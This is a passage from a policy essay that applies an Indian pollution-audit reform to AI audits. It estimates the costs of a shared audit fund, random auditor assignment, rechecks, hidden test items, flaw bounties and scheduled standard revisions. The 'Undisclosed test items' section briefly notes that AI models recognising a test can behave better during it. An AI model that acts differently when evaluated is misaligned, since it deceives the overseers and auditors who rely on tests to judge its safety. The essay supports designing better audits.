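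- In the second year, the more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also took readings at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors reported that 73% of plants were just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance for about 29% of readings.

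The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly when the central pool paid them. The old system therefore failed mainly because of its incentives, not because of a shortage of honest or competent auditors.

Plants in the new system also polluted less, mostly because of cleaner water. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. The size of this effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

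The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the improvement. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of those where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate reports mattered to plants only when the regulator was likely to act on them. An honest AI audit might similarly change little if nobody could delay a release or fine the developer because of it.

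Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four parts, because every plant in the new system got all of them. They have some evidence that the bonus for accuracy helped, since auditors reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as the bonus began. They also warn that the results might fade over a longer period, for instance if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

Auditors' pay nearly doubled under the reform, but buyers had started to get real audits, so the higher price did not mean that auditing had become less efficient. The researchers tentatively estimate that the whole reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution.

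### What similar reforms would cost in AI

The table gives rough costs for six changes to a market of 24 audits a year, the volume the Massachusetts bill might create. At $700,000 each, these audits would cost about $17 million a year. The costs of the changes depend on invented but plausible assumptions, explained after the table.

| Change | Extra cost per year | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|
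| A common fund pays auditors | $0.8 million | Part of the Gujarat reform; only a proposal in AI |
| Random assignment for three years | $0.2 million | Part of the Gujarat reform; untried in required AI audits |
| Rechecks of 20% of audits | $3.4 million | Part of the Gujarat reform; untried in required AI audits |
| Undisclosed test items | $2.0 million | Used in AI benchmarks, but not yet a standard part of required audits |
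| Payment for verified flaws | $1.0 million | Used in voluntary bug bounties |
| Standards revised on a schedule | $2.3 million | Used in pollution law; untried in required AI audits |

All six together would add nearly $10 million, or almost 60%. A learning curve that cut the cost of audits by a third over ten years would not offset this increase. The extra spending would be worthwhile only if it helped auditors find more problems or led developers to build safer models.

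**A common fund.** Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies pay into a fund that chooses and pays assessors. They estimate that if each company contributed 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, the largest would each pay about $10 million to $50 million. Eight developers paying $10 million each would raise $80 million, far more than the 24 audits would cost. The table includes 5% of the audit budget for running the fund.

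The harder problem is getting companies to join and stay. Koivula and Tlaie propose starting the fund through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and having an independent non-profit run it. A company that disliked its assessor's findings could still threaten to leave the fund, so a compulsory levy would protect assessors better. A fund also doesn't remove other conflicts of interest. For example, an assessor may own shares in a developer or hope to work there. Banning such ties would shrink an already small pool of experts.

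**Random assignment.** Koivula and Tlaie suggest rotating assessors after a set period. Gujarat's three-year limit shows that rotation is not enough by itself, because each new auditor still wanted to please clients. Random assignment removes the client's choice, but frequent reassignment can waste what auditors have learned about a developer. If a new auditor needs 300 hours to learn a developer's systems, at $200 an hour, replacing the auditors of eight developers every year would cost $480,000 a year. Replacing them every three years would cost an average of $160,000 a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn about a client.

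The draw would also have to be limited to auditors with the right skills. If only two firms could test for biological weapons risks, a developer might easily guess which it would get. Developers would need a way to object to an auditor with a real conflict of interest, but if they could object repeatedly, they would again be able to choose their own auditor.

AI audits are easier to recheck than pollution audits in one respect. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a developer can save an exact copy of a model for a second team to test months later. However, red-teaming is a search, so two competent teams may find different flaws. A recheck could confirm that an auditor ran the tests it reported, but one missed flaw would not prove that the auditor had been careless.

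A regulator could deal with this by occasionally giving auditors a model with planted flaws. This would reveal the shrinking audits in the earlier example, because auditors would find fewer of the flaws each year. The regulator would need to plant many flaws, because with 20, a fall from 17 found to 13 might be bad luck, but with 100, a fall from 86 to 64 almost certainly would not be.

Rechecks deter cheating only if

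chance of a recheck × loss if caught > saving from skipping the work

If an auditor could save $500,000 by doing a superficial audit, and the regulator rechecked 20% of audits, the penalty for being caught would have to exceed $2.5 million to deter the auditor. Withholding the $700,000 fee would be far too little. Losing a licence, and with it several years of work, might be enough.

**Undisclosed test items.** Plants in Gujarat knew when their auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls that day. AI models that recognise a test can similarly behave better during it, and a developer that knows the questions can train its model on them. A regulator can measure the effect of that training by keeping some items secret. If a model scores 95% on the public items and 70% on hidden ones of equal difficulty, the developer has probably trained it for the test.

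Hidden test items don't stay hidden for long, because a developer can record every question that an auditor sends to its model. Auditors could run the tests on secure computers that the developer can't monitor, but the developer would then have to trust the auditors with a valuable model. Otherwise, auditors need a supply of new items. The table assumes five new private tests a year at $400,000 each.

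**Payment for verified flaws.** Under a mandate, payments like those in Anthropic's bug bounties would give auditors a reason to keep looking after they had done the minimum, but also a reason to exaggerate. The Gujarat scheme avoided this by rewarding readings that matched the engineers' measurements rather than high ones. An AI scheme could pay only for flaws that a second tester reproduced.

Checking the claims costs money. If the reward is $10,000, each check costs $2,000 and only one claim in five is valid, each verified flaw costs $20,000. Fifty verified flaws a year would cost $1 million. The regulator could charge a small deposit for each claim to discourage weak ones, but that might also drive away independent researchers with little money.

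**Revising standards on a schedule.** Local Law 144 still requires the same few ratios even though researchers have documented what they miss. A fixed date for revision would make it less likely that a weak requirement stays in force because nobody revisits it. Testing firms would also know when to expect demand for something better, and the ratchet effect would be weaker. The cost in the table is for a permanent team of five, at the $464,000 per person implied by AVERI's budget.

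Each revision makes some of the auditors' experience obsolete, and a completely new test makes it impossible to compare one year's results with the next. A regulator could limit both problems by replacing half the items at a time. If a developer's score then rose on the old half but not on the new one, the regulator would have reason to suspect that the developer had only learned the test.

Publishing audits properly would cost much less than any of these changes. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching employers' websites, where some employers had replaced old reports with new ones at the same address. They recommend that the enforcing agency keep every audit in one public place, in a standard format. If AI audits also had to state how many hours the auditor worked, what access they had and what tests they ran, customers could at least see when a developer had bought a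 weaker check than its rivals.
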